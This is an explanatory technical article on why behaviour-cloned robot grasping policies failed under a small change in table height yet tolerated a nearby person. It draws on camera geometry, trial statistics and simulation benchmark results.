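# Why behaviour-cloned robot policies can fail when a table moves a few centimetres yet ignore a person nearby

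## How a robot policy is cloned from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a robot by example. Engineers record many demonstrations of a task, pair the sensor readings at each moment with the movement that followed, and fit a neural network to those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. The fitted network is called a policy, which is a function from observations to movements. A policy that works mainly from camera images is a visuomotor policy. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1988 vehicle steered by a neural network, and it is still the basis of most large robot-learning systems (Park and Levine, 2026, *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*).

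Behaviour-cloned robot policies can be fragile in ways their designers do not foresee. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a robot to grasp objects from a table. They found that changing the table's height by a few centimetres eliminated most of the robot's success, while a person standing nearby barely reduced it. Explaining this pattern requires knowing the policy's inputs, outputs and training objective, which this section describes using their robot as an example.

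### One grasp, step by step

The robot has two arms but grasps only with the left. One camera is fixed overhead and another is mounted on the left wrist. A motion-planning program, rather than a person, provided the demonstrations. It built a three-dimensional map of the scene from the overhead camera, chose an object and computed a path to it. The team collected more than 3,000 demonstrations this way, using fixed lighting, a pink mat on the table, and a set of blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit.

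To make the trained policy pick up a can, the operator selects a point on the can in the overhead image, and the software cuts out a patch of 64 by 64 pixels around it. This patch serves as the instruction. The policy receives it together with the two camera images and the proprioceptive state, which is the robot's reading of its own joint angles or gripper position.

Encoders then turn all this into numbers that the rest of the network can use. Each camera has its own image network, and a further layer condenses that network's output into 128 short vectors. Smaller networks process the patch and the joint readings. More layers then combine the results into an embedding, a large array of numbers that represents the whole observation. The rest of the policy receives no other information about the scene, so if two scenes produce the same embedding, the policy cannot respond to them differently,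 however different they look to a person.

The policy computes a short sequence of actions, often called an action chunk, from the embedding. The simpler of the two DeepMind policies outputs chunks of ten successive sets of joint angles, with 14 angles in each set because the robot has two arms. The data run at ten steps a second, so each chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out all ten steps without using its cameras, then takes new images and computes the next chunk. The other policy, a hybrid, has an additional mode for crossing open space, in which it outputs a single point for the arm to reach and a motion planner computes the path.

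Many policies execute only part of each chunk. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which gave diffusion policies their name, describes a policy that takes in the two most recent observations, predicts 16 actions, usually executes eight of them and then predicts again. Executing more actions before predicting again makes the robot less likely to switch back and forth between two plans, but it cannot respond to anything new until those actions are finished.

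This loop of observing and acting gives the policy several chances to correct itself when the table has moved. Even if it spends the first second moving toward the wrong height, it can still succeed if the next wrist image shows the can in an unexpected place and the policy adjusts. Whether it adjusts depends on what it learned.

### What the loss measures

Write D for the set of demonstrations, o for an observation in it, a for the action that the demonstrator took there, and π(o) for the action that the policy computes from o. In its simplest form the behaviour-cloning loss is

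L = average over all pairs (o, a) in D of ‖π(o) − a‖²

This is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Training adjusts the network's parameters until L is small. For policies that output probabilities instead of a single action, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the corresponding objective, which is to minimise the average of −log π(a | o) and so make the recorded actions probable. The details vary with the robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a set of experiments on one industrial arm, includes a cloned policy whose action consists of six small displacements and a command to open or close the gripper. The displacements get a squared-error or similar loss, the gripper command gets a classification loss, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the two.

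No term in L records whether the fingers closed on the can or whether the can left the table. If the actions are gripper positions, a two-centimetre error in mid-air on the way to the can adds exactly as much to the loss as a two-centimetre error at the moment of closing, although the first is harmless and the second loses the grasp. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, call the training objective "only a surrogate" for task success, and the Stanford AI Lab summary of their work concludes that engineers have to try each candidate policy on the robot to know which is good. Measuring the loss on demonstrations held back from training does not solve this problem. According to *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), earlier work had already found this held-out loss to be a weak guide.

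The average also runs only over observations in D. Two policies that output the same movements for every observation in D have the same loss, but they can output quite different movements for a scene that no demonstration contains.

A cloned policy can reach such scenes through its own actions. In most supervised learning, a wrong prediction does not affect the next input, but a robot's action affects what its cameras record next. A small movement error leads to a slightly unfamiliar image, which may lead to a larger error. Low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the robot is running, as *Physical AI* notes.

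### Diffusion policies, vision-language-action models and kinds of action

Squared error also works badly when there are several good ways to do a task. Chi and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to get round a block to push it from the far side. If half the demonstrations pass on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared error lies in between, and the robot runs into the block. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives this averaging as a reason for using policies that generate actions by sampling.

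A diffusion policy is a behaviour-cloned policy that learns to remove noise from recorded actions. In training, the software adds random noise ε to a recorded action sequence a, and a network N estimates that noise from the observation o, the noisy sequence and the noise level k. The loss is the average of ‖ε − N(o, a + ε, k)‖². At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in small steps until a usable movement remains. One random start may produce a pass on the left and another a pass on the right, but each produces a whole movement of one kind. Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network learns the direction from noise to the recorded action. Both methods are still behaviour cloning because the training target comes from the recording, and neither loss measures success at the task.

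A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a large network already trained on images and text, and takes its instructions in words. Early VLAs produced actions much as a language model produces sentences, one token at a time. They divided the range of each action number into bins and treated each bin as a token. Ten steps of seven numbers each therefore took 70 tokens, and *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes later tokenisers that compress the whole chunk into a shorter sequence. More recent VLAs, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), instead attach a diffusion or flow-matching generator to the pretrained network. The model π0, one of the examples in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), works this way. A VLA is defined by its pretrained network and verbal instructions,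 so it may generate actions by the same method as a diffusion policy. The DeepMind policies use pretrained image encoders but take an image patch as their instruction, so they are not VLAs in this sense.

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute actions, which specify a target position, from relative actions, which specify a displacement. If the gripper is 30 centimetres above the robot's base and the can is 12 centimetres above it, the absolute command is "go to 12" and the relative command is "go down 18". In a chunk of actions, each displacement may be measured from the previous step or from the robot's position at the start of the chunk. Both kinds of command can refer to either the gripper's position or the joint angles. Going by the published description, the DeepMind policies use absolute actions,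 because they output joint angles for the arm to pass through.

Relative actions don't by themselves correct for a moved table, at least not for the arm's first movement. If the table and the can are raised by three centimetres and the arm starts where it was, the correct absolute command changes from 12 to 15, and the correct relative command changes from "down 18" to "down 15". With either kind of action, the policy has to get the three-centimetre change from its observations.

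### Factors, success and two ways to fail

A factor is one feature of the scene or setup that an experimenter can vary by itself, such as the colour of the light, the height of the table or the presence of a person. Majumdar and colleagues call the conditions of the training data nominal, and test a policy by changing one factor at a time from there. The result is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. This term is broader than the compounding of errors described above, because the shift can come from the policy's own mistakes or from somebody adjusting the table before the robot has moved.

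Experimenters usually measure a policy's performance by its success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. They vary the objects and their starting positions between trials so that the rate does not depend on one lucky arrangement. Each trial counts as either a success or a failure, so a grasp that misses by a few millimetres scores zero, as does an arm that swings in the wrong direction.

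That loses some information, because a changed factor can defeat a policy in two opposite ways. Under-reaction is failure because the correct action changed and the policy's action did not change enough. Someone who climbs a staircase with one step higher than the others, lifts a foot by the usual amount and trips has under-reacted. Over-reaction is failure because the correct action stayed the same and the policy's action changed. A driver who swerves off the road to avoid a shadow has over-reacted. (The pair does not cover everything. A policy might respond to a raised table with a large movement in the wrong direction, which fits neither description well.)

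A drop in the success rate cannot by itself show whether the policy reacted too little or too much to the changed factor. Telling these apart requires comparing how the correct action changed between the two conditions with how the policy's action changed. The answer determines whether a repair should make the policy more or less sensitive to that factor.

Designers often use the term "nuisance factors" for factors they regard as incidental to the task, but some of these factors change the movement the robot has to make. Coloured light does not, because the can stays where it was and the correct grasp is the same. A person beside the table does not change the movement either, provided that the person stays out of the arm's way. A change in table height does, because the can moves with the table and the fingers have to close at a different height, even though the instruction is still to pick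 up the can.

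## The experiment with a moved table and a nearby person

Majumdar and colleagues wanted to predict a policy's weak points from edited photographs, without running the robot. They checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on hardware, and the figures for the table and the person come from those trials. They posted the study in February 2025 and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning that September.

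The researchers chose grasping partly because it is fairly easy to learn. A policy that has learned an easy task works in some conditions that were not in its training data, so its remaining weak points are harder to predict than those of a policy that fails everywhere.

### The robot and its two policies

The robot has Kuka IIWA arms and picks up objects with a Weiss gripper. The motion planner chose its target objects at random while collecting the demonstrations. The table's height presumably stayed fixed, like the lighting and the mat. The description of the training conditions does not list the height, but the study treats a different height as a departure from those conditions.

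The planner had an advantage over the policies because its three-dimensional map gave it each object's measured height, while the policies have to infer height from colour images and joint readings.

Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, but the hybrid policy learned to output a single point for its motion planner, instead of a chunk of joint angles, whenever the arm is far from any object. The network chooses the point and the planner only finds a path to it, so the planner does not protect the robot if the network misjudges the table's height.

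The hybrid policy also has a much smaller embedding, with 512 numbers per observation compared with about 264,000 (a 515 by 513 array) for the plain policy. If both policies have the same weakness, the size of the embedding and the form of the output are unlikely to be the cause. But the policies share their data and the design of their image encoders, so they are not two independent experiments.

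### Twelve changed conditions

The team first ran each policy 30 times in nominal conditions, varying the objects, their locations and the target, and then at least 20 times in each of twelve changed conditions. The robot had up to 30 policy steps to complete a grasp. If a step means one action chunk, the plain policy could observe the scene 30 times in about half a minute, which gave it many chances to correct a bad first movement.

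The table below groups the twelve conditions and gives the hybrid policy's results in the terms Majumdar and colleagues use in their summary. The third column is based on whether each factor changes the correct movement.

| What changed | Conditions | Correct grasp | Effect on the hybrid policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light: red, green, blue | 3 | Same | Moderate |
| Colour of the table background: red, green, blue | 3 | Same | Moderate |
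| An added object: black rubbish bin, white rubbish bin, laptop, candle | 4 | Same, though some objects are partly hidden | Mild |
| A person close to the table | 1 | Same | Mild or none |
| Height of the table | 1 | Different | Severe |

### What happened

Both policies succeeded in about 65% of nominal trials. Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced success to about 10%. The success rate stayed roughly constant when a person was close to the table.

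Changing the table height severely impaired both policies. It was the hybrid policy's worst condition, and it impaired the plain policy even more. Blue light also impaired the plain policy more than the hybrid.

Some of the losses described as "moderate" were large. Retraining the hybrid policy with extra demonstrations later raised its success under the red and green lights and on the red and green backgrounds between twofold and fivefold. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, all four rates must have started at 50% or lower, and at least one at 20% or lower. The hybrid policy was therefore sensitive to colour as well as to height; the exceptions were the added objects and the person.

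Not all robot policies are sensitive to changes in lighting. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, models kept success rates of 90 to 100% despite added shadows, shifts in colour temperature and 500-fold changes in intensity. However, those changes are less unusual than lighting a room entirely in blue, and the models had been trained differently.

Majumdar and colleagues describe the contrast between the table and the person as the reverse of what one might expect. They point out that the objects had been in many positions on the table during training, so a policy might be expected to cope when they moved again. A person standing closer than anyone had in training looks like the bigger disturbance.

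The argument about object positions has a gap, because moving a can around a table changes its horizontal position but not the height of the surface under it. The demonstrations could therefore contain thousands of object positions but only one table height. The objects themselves differed in height (a plush toy is taller than a small block), but the policy could learn to handle that variation from each object's appearance.

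### How much 20 trials can establish

A success rate from 20 trials is a rough estimate. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. For a rate of 65% in 20 trials, the interval extends about 21 percentage points either way. Majumdar and colleagues similarly describe an error of 0.19 in their predictions as roughly the noise expected from about 20 trials.

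The simple formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) sets out for robot experiments of ten trials each:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The formula requires whole numbers of successes, so the next table lists the counts closest to the rates of about 65% and 10%. These counts are based on the assumptions that there were exactly 20 trials in each changed condition and that "roughly constant" means 65%.

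| Condition | Assumed successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% |
| Table height changed | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |
| Person close by | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |

The effect of table height remains clear despite this. Its interval is far from the nominal one, and combining the two puts the true fall between about 30 and 73 percentage points. If height made no difference, a gap this wide would occur about once in 10,000 experiments (by Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions). Testing two policies under twelve conditions gave 24 results, too few to make such an unlikely gap plausible by chance. The exact figure of 10% is less reliable, because the most extreme of many results is usually a little exaggerated.

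The finding about the person is much weaker. Combining the nominal and person intervals in the same way gives a range for the change in success rate from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 23. If a person nearby cut the success rate from 65% to 45%, which would matter to anyone deploying the robot, an experiment of this size would detect the fall only about three times in ten at the usual 5% significance level. "Roughly constant" fairly describes the observed rate, but it does not establish that the person had no effect.

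The trials do show that the height change reduced the policy's success rate more than the person's presence did. The policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the person nearby and 2 of 20 with the height changed. The intervals do not overlap, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments. The person's effect on its own remains uncertain and could be anywhere from nothing to quite a large reduction.

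Finer comparisons would take far more trials. According to *Physical AI*, an experimenter needs about 356 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Ruling out a ten-point effect of the person would take a similar number in each condition. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in which one policy leads by 18 points after 20 trials each, but there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the other is actually better. The order of the DeepMind conditions in the middle of the range is therefore unreliable.

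The study is not unusually small. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual size of a robot manipulation evaluation at 10 to 60 trials, often with no report of whether the comparisons are statistically valid. Trials are few because running a real robot takes time and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. Researchers can learn more from each trial by scoring how far the robot got. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a case in which establishing a difference takes 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. In the moved-table trials, recording where the fingers closed relative to the object would also have shown whether the policy under-reacted to the move.

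All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated when they share a setup or an operator. If the team ran all 20 trials at one new table height, which would be the practical choice, the trials would give a decent estimate for that height but provide little information about others. Similarly, 20 trials with one person standing in one place would cover only one of the ways people stand near tables.

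### Other differences between the conditions

The height condition may have involved a change of colour. To predict its effect, the team edited nominal images by using an image generator to recolour the pink mat, then software to zoom in on the part of the image containing the table. Only the zoom imitates a change of height. Majumdar and colleagues describe the physical condition only as a change of table height that moves the objects relative to the overhead camera. Still, they intended the edits to resemble the physical conditions, and the obvious reason to recolour the mat would be that the real table also looked different.

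If the real mat did change, the fall to 10% combines the effects of height and colour. Colour could account for much of it, because the hybrid policy's success rate was 20% or lower in at least one condition where only the colour of the light or the background had changed, and twenty trials can't reliably distinguish 20% from 10%. But the team found that changing the height reduced success more than changing the background colour, which suggests that colour would not explain the whole fall. Using the same mat at both heights, or also testing the new mat at the old height, would separate the two effects.

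It is easier to rule out that the arm physically could not grasp objects at the new height, because the team again used the robot itself to collect about 100 demonstrations with the table height changed for the retraining experiment. The objects were within reach, but the policy sent the arm to the wrong place or closed the gripper at the wrong time.

The person was a less novel change than the table. Someone stood closer than in training, which implies that people were already visible further away in some of the training images. The policy may therefore have been trained on demonstrations in which a person was in view and the correct grasp was the same. As described, the training included no demonstrations at a second table height. The comparison therefore can't show that people in general are harmless to such policies, and a policy trained in an empty room might have reacted differently.

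Majumdar and colleagues tested only one size of each change, so their results can be used to compare the effects of the table and the person only at those sizes. They give the height change as "a few centimeters", without an exact figure or a direction. A one-centimetre change might have made little difference, and a person leaning over the table might have ruined every grasp. There is also no natural scale for comparing a change in table height with a person's steps towards the robot.

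A later simulation benchmark, *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), handles this more carefully. It raises or lowers the work surface by 1, 2, 4, 7 or 10 centimetres, and moves every loose object by the same amount, to show how large a shift makes a policy start to fail. A check in the simulator also confirmed that the robot stands on the floor, not on the table. If the arm were bolted to the table, it would rise with the objects, and the movement needed to reach them would stay the same.

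The closest thing to a follow-up on real hardware is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), which reports more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a vision-language-action model on a different two-armed robot. Some trials added coloured cloths to the background, small and large plush toys as distractions, or unfamiliar objects to pick up. For the strongest version, the toys reduced performance the least and the unfamiliar objects reduced it the most. This agrees with the earlier finding that added objects mattered less than background colour. No trial varied the table height or put a person beside the table, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the contrast between those two changes.

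## What a few centimetres of table height do to the image and the grasp

The DeepMind policies had to infer the table's height from colour images. A colour camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so an object on a raised table can look almost the same as one in a slightly different position on the table at its original height. The policy can therefore misjudge where the object is.

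### A worked example

In a pinhole camera, the standard simple model of a camera, all light passes through a single point. Suppose such a camera points straight down from 1.00 m above a table, and a small object lies 30 cm to one side of the spot directly below it. (These numbers are an illustration, not measurements of the DeepMind robot.) The object appears at a distance u from the centre of the image, where

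u = f × X / Z

Here X is the object's sideways distance, Z is its depth below the camera, and f is the focal length in pixels, which sets the scale of the image. With f = 600, the object appears at pixel 600 × 0.30 / 1.00 = 180.

If the table rises by 5 cm with the object on it, the depth falls to 0.95 m and the object moves to pixel 189.5, although it has not moved sideways. A policy that has learned to convert pixels to positions at the old depth will place the object at 189.5 × 1.00 / 600 = 0.316 m, which is 1.6 cm too far out. The policy will also aim for the old table height, which is 5 cm too low.

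| Table | Depth | Object's pixel | Width of a 4 cm object | Sideways error | Height error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered 5 cm | 1.05 m | 171.4 | 22.9 pixels | 1.4 cm too far in | 5 cm too high |
| Unchanged | 1.00 m | 180.0 | 24.0 pixels | None | None |
| Raised 5 cm | 0.95 m | 189.5 | 25.3 pixels | 1.6 cm too far out | 5 cm too low |

The height error is the same everywhere on the table, but the sideways error is zero directly below the camera and grows as the line from the camera to the object tilts away from vertical. Many robots have a camera that views the table at a slant, which makes the sideways error larger. At 45 degrees from vertical, a 5 cm rise produces a 5 cm sideways error.

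The object's apparent size is only a weak clue to its distance. When the table rises, the 4 cm object looks only about 1.3 pixels wider, and an object 4.2 cm wide would look just as big with the table at its original height. The blocks, toys and artificial fruit in the DeepMind demonstrations presumably differed in width by much more than 2 mm. Many policies also shrink their images before processing them. Reducing an image from 640 pixels across to 224, the input size for π0 and its successor π0.5 in the benchmark *LIBERO-RIG*, would cut the 1.3 pixels to less than half a pixel.

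Whether these errors ruin a grasp depends on the gripper. The simulated gripper in LIBERO-RIG opens to 79 mm, which leaves almost 2 cm free on each side of a centred 4 cm object. If the gripper were off by 1.6 cm in the direction its fingers close, the object would still just about fit between them.

The height error is more serious. The finger pads are about 16 mm tall, so suppose the policy has learned to centre them 2 cm above the table, halfway up a 4 cm object. If the table drops by more than 2.8 cm, the pads close above the object and grip nothing. If it rises by more than 1.2 cm, the pads hit the tabletop before they reach their target height. In this example, a policy that ignores the change would therefore fail if the table moved 5 cm in either direction.

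*PointVLA* (2025) describes a bread-handling task in which the bread lay on a layer of foam 3 mm thick during training. When the experimenters replaced it with foam 52 mm thick, four policies that worked from ordinary images found the bread, pushed down on it and tried to grasp it at the old height. A fifth policy, which also received a three-dimensional point cloud from a depth sensor, adjusted its gripper and picked the bread up. The first four policies clearly under-reacted, because the correct movement changed by about 5 cm and they kept to the one they had learned. The test used one task and one new height, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

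### Many object positions but one table height

As long as the table's height is fixed, Z is effectively constant and each pixel corresponds to one spot on the table. A network can then reproduce all the demonstrations, however many object positions they contain, by learning to convert pixels to positions and learning one height for each kind of object.

Because object positions varied during training, an object on the raised table can appear where an object at a different position appeared in training. In the worked example, an object 31.6 cm from the centre appeared at pixel 189.5 during training, and the correct movement was to reach out 31.6 cm and down to the old height. When the table rises 5 cm, an object 30 cm from the centre appears at the same pixel, so the policy can output the same movement, reaching too far and too low.

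Demonstrations at a second table height would break this link, because the same object pixel would then require two different movements. The network could no longer fit both from that pixel alone, so training would favour any other cue that distinguished the two heights.

### Other cues to height

Such cues exist, and some are easy to detect. In the worked example, a mat 80 cm wide spans 480 pixels before the table rises and about 505 after, a change of about 25 pixels compared with 1.3 for the object. But if the mat is the same size in every training image, the loss does not train the network to connect that size with the height of the grasp.

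The mat alone also can't show whether the table has risen or the camera has dropped. Lowering the camera by 5 cm enlarges the mat and the objects in the image exactly as much as raising the table by 5 cm, but it doesn't change the correct grasp. Only something that is not on the table can distinguish the two cases. The floor, for example, grows in the image when the camera is lowered but not when the table is raised. The robot's base and arm can also distinguish them if they are in view.

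Researchers who study moved cameras already treat the surroundings as a source of information about where the camera is. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) compares policies on two versions of its tasks. In one, the robot stays fixed relative to the table and the floor. In the other, the experimenters vary the robot's position on the table and the table's position relative to the floor, so that policies cannot use either to locate the camera. A policy trained in fixed surroundings may come to depend on the table's edges as landmarks without anyone intending it, and those landmarks are misleading when the table has moved.

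A camera on the wrist gives a much stronger signal because it gets close to the object. At the same focal length and a distance of 20 cm, a 4 cm object is 120 pixels wide. If the table rises by 5 cm while the hand stays where it is, the width becomes 160 pixels. In *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out another advantage of the wrist view. If the table, object and hand all rise by the same amount, the view from the hand stays the same, while the view from a fixed camera changes. A rule such as "close the fingers when the object fills this much of the wrist image" therefore works at any table height.

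Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of table height on a real robot arm that picked up a sponge from among other objects. They trained two policies by behaviour cloning on 360 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely. One policy received images from a wrist camera and the other from a fixed camera, and both received the gripper's position. Each succeeded in 85% of trials under the training conditions. With the table 2.5 cm lower, the wrist-camera policy succeeded in 80% of trials and the fixed-camera policy in 60%. With the table 2.5 cm higher, the rates were 85% and 35%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap at the lower height could easily be chance. A gap as wide as the one at the higher height would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

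The DeepMind robot also had a wrist camera, but its policies still failed when the table moved, possibly because they relied mostly on the overhead camera. Hsu and colleagues found that adding a fixed view to the wrist view made policies worse in new conditions, because it let them overfit to details of the training scene. In simulated tasks, limiting how much information the network could take from the fixed view reduced failures in changed conditions by 64%, compared with using both views freely. Those policies learned by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, and the changes covered more than table height, so the result only suggests what may have happened on the DeepMind robot.

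### Movement between one image and the next

A wrist image can correct a grasp only if it arrives in time. The plain DeepMind policy takes new images once a second. At a descent speed of 10 cm a second (again an illustrative figure), the gripper travels 10 cm between images. Suppose the policy takes an image when the fingers are 8 cm above their usual closing height, then outputs the whole remaining descent. If the table is 5 cm higher than usual, the fingers reach the new grasping height after 3 cm, or about a third of a second. If the policy didn't detect the higher table in that last image, the arm continues downwards for the rest of the chunk unless it is blocked.

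If the table is lowered, the fingers close on air, but the policy can try again because the next image shows the object still below them. To recover, the policy has to open the gripper and move it further down. A motion planner with accurate height measurements probably misses few grasps, so the demonstrations may contain hardly any examples of this recovery.

LIBERO-RIG tested whether more frequent images help with a different fault, a slowed control loop. It cut the simulated robot's rate from 20 commands a second to five. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that carries out eight commands for each set of images, then went 1.6 seconds without new images instead of 0.4, and each command moved the arm further than it had in training. Its success rate fell to 10% of normal. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this only to 21%, but taking images every 0.4 seconds again raised it to 80%. For π0.5,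 which normally takes new images after five commands, the slower loop cut success to 50% of normal. More frequent images raised that to 89%, and extra time raised it to 80%.

The same benefit is likely to apply when the table moves, because an arm heading for the wrong height, like one that has travelled too far, needs correcting from a new image. This requires the policy to change its movement in response to that image.

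### Current models in simulation

LIBERO-RIG, from October 2026, provides the most detailed measurements so far of the effect of table height. It changes the robot's hardware and setup in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, while keeping the tasks the same. The table-height test ran eight VLAs on only the two groups of tasks with adjustable tables. Each group has ten tasks with 50 fixed starting arrangements per task, which gives 1,000 attempts per model at each size of shift. Each attempt either raises or lowers the table, following a list drawn up in advance, so the rates below combine both directions.

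The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the two groups of tasks. The second column is the number of commands the robot carries out before the model receives new images.

| Model | Commands per observation | No shift | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 92.2 |
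| Cosmos Policy | 16 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 71.5 | 90.3 |
| π0 | 5 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 86.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 91.4 | 69.3 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| OFT-Plus | 8 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 45.6 | 78.5 |
| MolmoAct | 8 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 72.9 |
| NORA | 5 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 38.7 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| X-VLA | 30 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 64.0 | 22.6 | 4.6 | 55.5 |

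A shift of 1 cm made almost no difference to any model, and most still performed well at 2 cm. At 4 cm, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy (built on a video-prediction model) lost about one percentage point or less, while X-VLA lost 34 points. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the attempts come from only 20 distinct tasks and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

At a shift of 10 cm, no model met the benchmark's simplest standard for tolerance, a success rate of at least 80%. π0.5 came close with 78.7%, which combines 88% on one group of tasks with 69% on the other. No model met the alternative standard either, which is 90% of the model's own normal success rate.

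The team checked each direction of shift separately, using either a scripted controller or the models' own results, and found that the tasks remained solvable in every case. A much higher or lower table may still be harder to reach, so some of the loss at 10 cm could come from the harder reach rather than from misjudging the height.

The results at 4 cm are hard to explain if the best models ignore the table's height. In the worked example, a policy that ignored the height would miss a 4 cm object once the table had moved by one to three centimetres. The objects in LIBERO have other shapes and sizes, but a model that succeeds 97% of the time after a 4 cm shift is very probably adjusting its movements. It must be getting the height from its cameras or from contact with the scene, because it receives no separate signal that the table has moved.

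### Why X-VLA and NORA did worst

X-VLA is the only one of the eight that outputs absolute actions; the others output relative ones. Absolute targets protected X-VLA well when the robot carried out commands slightly too strongly or in a slightly rotated direction, because the arm can keep closing the gap to a fixed target, so these errors shrink as it moves. When the table moves, the target itself may be wrong, and the arm would then bring the hand accurately to the wrong height.

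This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark cannot confirm it, and its designers describe the links between action type and sensitivity as associations. X-VLA also has different training data and carries out 30 commands, or 1.5 seconds of movement, before it receives new images. The obvious test is to run the same model with relative actions. The team tried converting X-VLA's outputs to relative movements, but the converted version failed at most tasks even with nothing shifted, and they discarded that run as an integration error.

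Infrequent images don't explain the failures on their own either. Cosmos Policy carries out 16 commands per observation, yet it tolerated a moved table about as well as π0.5 up to 7 cm. NORA takes new images after every five commands but did almost as badly as X-VLA overall. NORA outputs relative movements, so absolute targets can't explain its failures.

NORA, however, is the only one of the eight models without a wrist camera. MolmoAct has one, but it has a similar success rate to NORA with no shift, generates its actions in a similar way and also receives no proprioceptive state. With a 7 cm shift, MolmoAct succeeded 64% of the time and NORA 39%. At 10 cm, the rates were 46% and 16%. This fits the sponge experiment, although the two models also differ in other ways.

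Training a policy on one change in the image need not help it with another that looks similar. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on altered scenes, including scenes with moved cameras. It coped better than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moved but no better when the table did. This may be because lowering the camera and raising the table enlarge the tabletop in the image in the same way, but the hand has to go to a new height only when the table moves. Training with moved cameras teaches a policy to keep its movement the same when the view changes, which is the wrong response to a moved table.

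### Newer tests on real robots

Real robots may be less tolerant than these simulated ones. In *Bridge3D*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained policies to press a bell with two tables at the same height, then introduced height differences of 1, 3 and 5 cm that were not in the training data. The performance of RDT, a 2024 VLA that works from ordinary images, fell sharply as the difference grew, even though the robot had both a wrist camera and a fixed one. A version of RDT with added 3D information from a depth camera lost less performance. Li and colleagues designed that version themselves, and pressing a bell is only one task, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to other robots. The benefit of measuring depth agrees with the bread experiment and with the geometry, since a depth camera supplies the value of Z that a colour image leaves out.

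Majumdar and colleagues also measured a steeper fall in success than any model in LIBERO-RIG showed at 4 cm. X-VLA, the most sensitive of the eight, kept about two thirds of its normal success at that distance, whereas the DeepMind policies kept less than a sixth. The possible change of mat colour could explain some of the difference, and so could the training data. VLAs usually train on recordings from many robots before they learn a particular set of tasks, and those recordings probably include tables of different heights. But this broader training cannot be the whole explanation, because X-VLA and NORA are VLAs too.

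## What demonstrations leave undetermined, and when a correlation is spurious

A small linear model shows how a single policy could fail when the table moves and still succeed when a person appears. (The numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a robot.) Suppose the policy chooses only the height at which the gripper closes, using the rule

a = w·h + v·p + b

Here a is the gripper's height above the floor, h is the table's height, and p is 1 if a person is nearby and 0 if not. Training sets the numbers w, v and b. The correct grasp is 2 cm above the tabletop, so the correct rule has w = 1, v = 0 and b = 0.02 m.

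### A factor that never varied

In every demonstration the table is 0.80 m high and nobody is nearby. The recorded gripper height is therefore always 0.82 m, and the loss is

L = (0.80w + b − 0.82)²

Because p is always zero, any value of the weight v gives the same loss. The loss depends on w and b only through one combination of them. The correct pair, w = 1 and b = 0.02, gives zero loss, but so does w = 0 with b = 0.82. More demonstrations under the same conditions repeat the same equation, so 3,000 of them constrain w no more than one does.

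Something other than the data must then determine w and v. Engineers often add a small penalty on the size of the weights, such as a multiple of w² + v², and leave the constant b unpenalised. The solution with the smallest penalty is w = 0, v = 0 and b = 0.82, so the policy closes the gripper at 0.82 m regardless of the table's height or who is in the room.

If the table drops to 0.72 m, the correct gripper height is 0.74 m, but the policy still outputs 0.82 m, which is 8 cm too high. If the table returns to 0.80 m and a person walks up, the correct height is 0.82 m, so the policy's error is zero. A policy that ignores both table height and nearby people therefore reproduces the whole contrast that Majumdar and colleagues reported.

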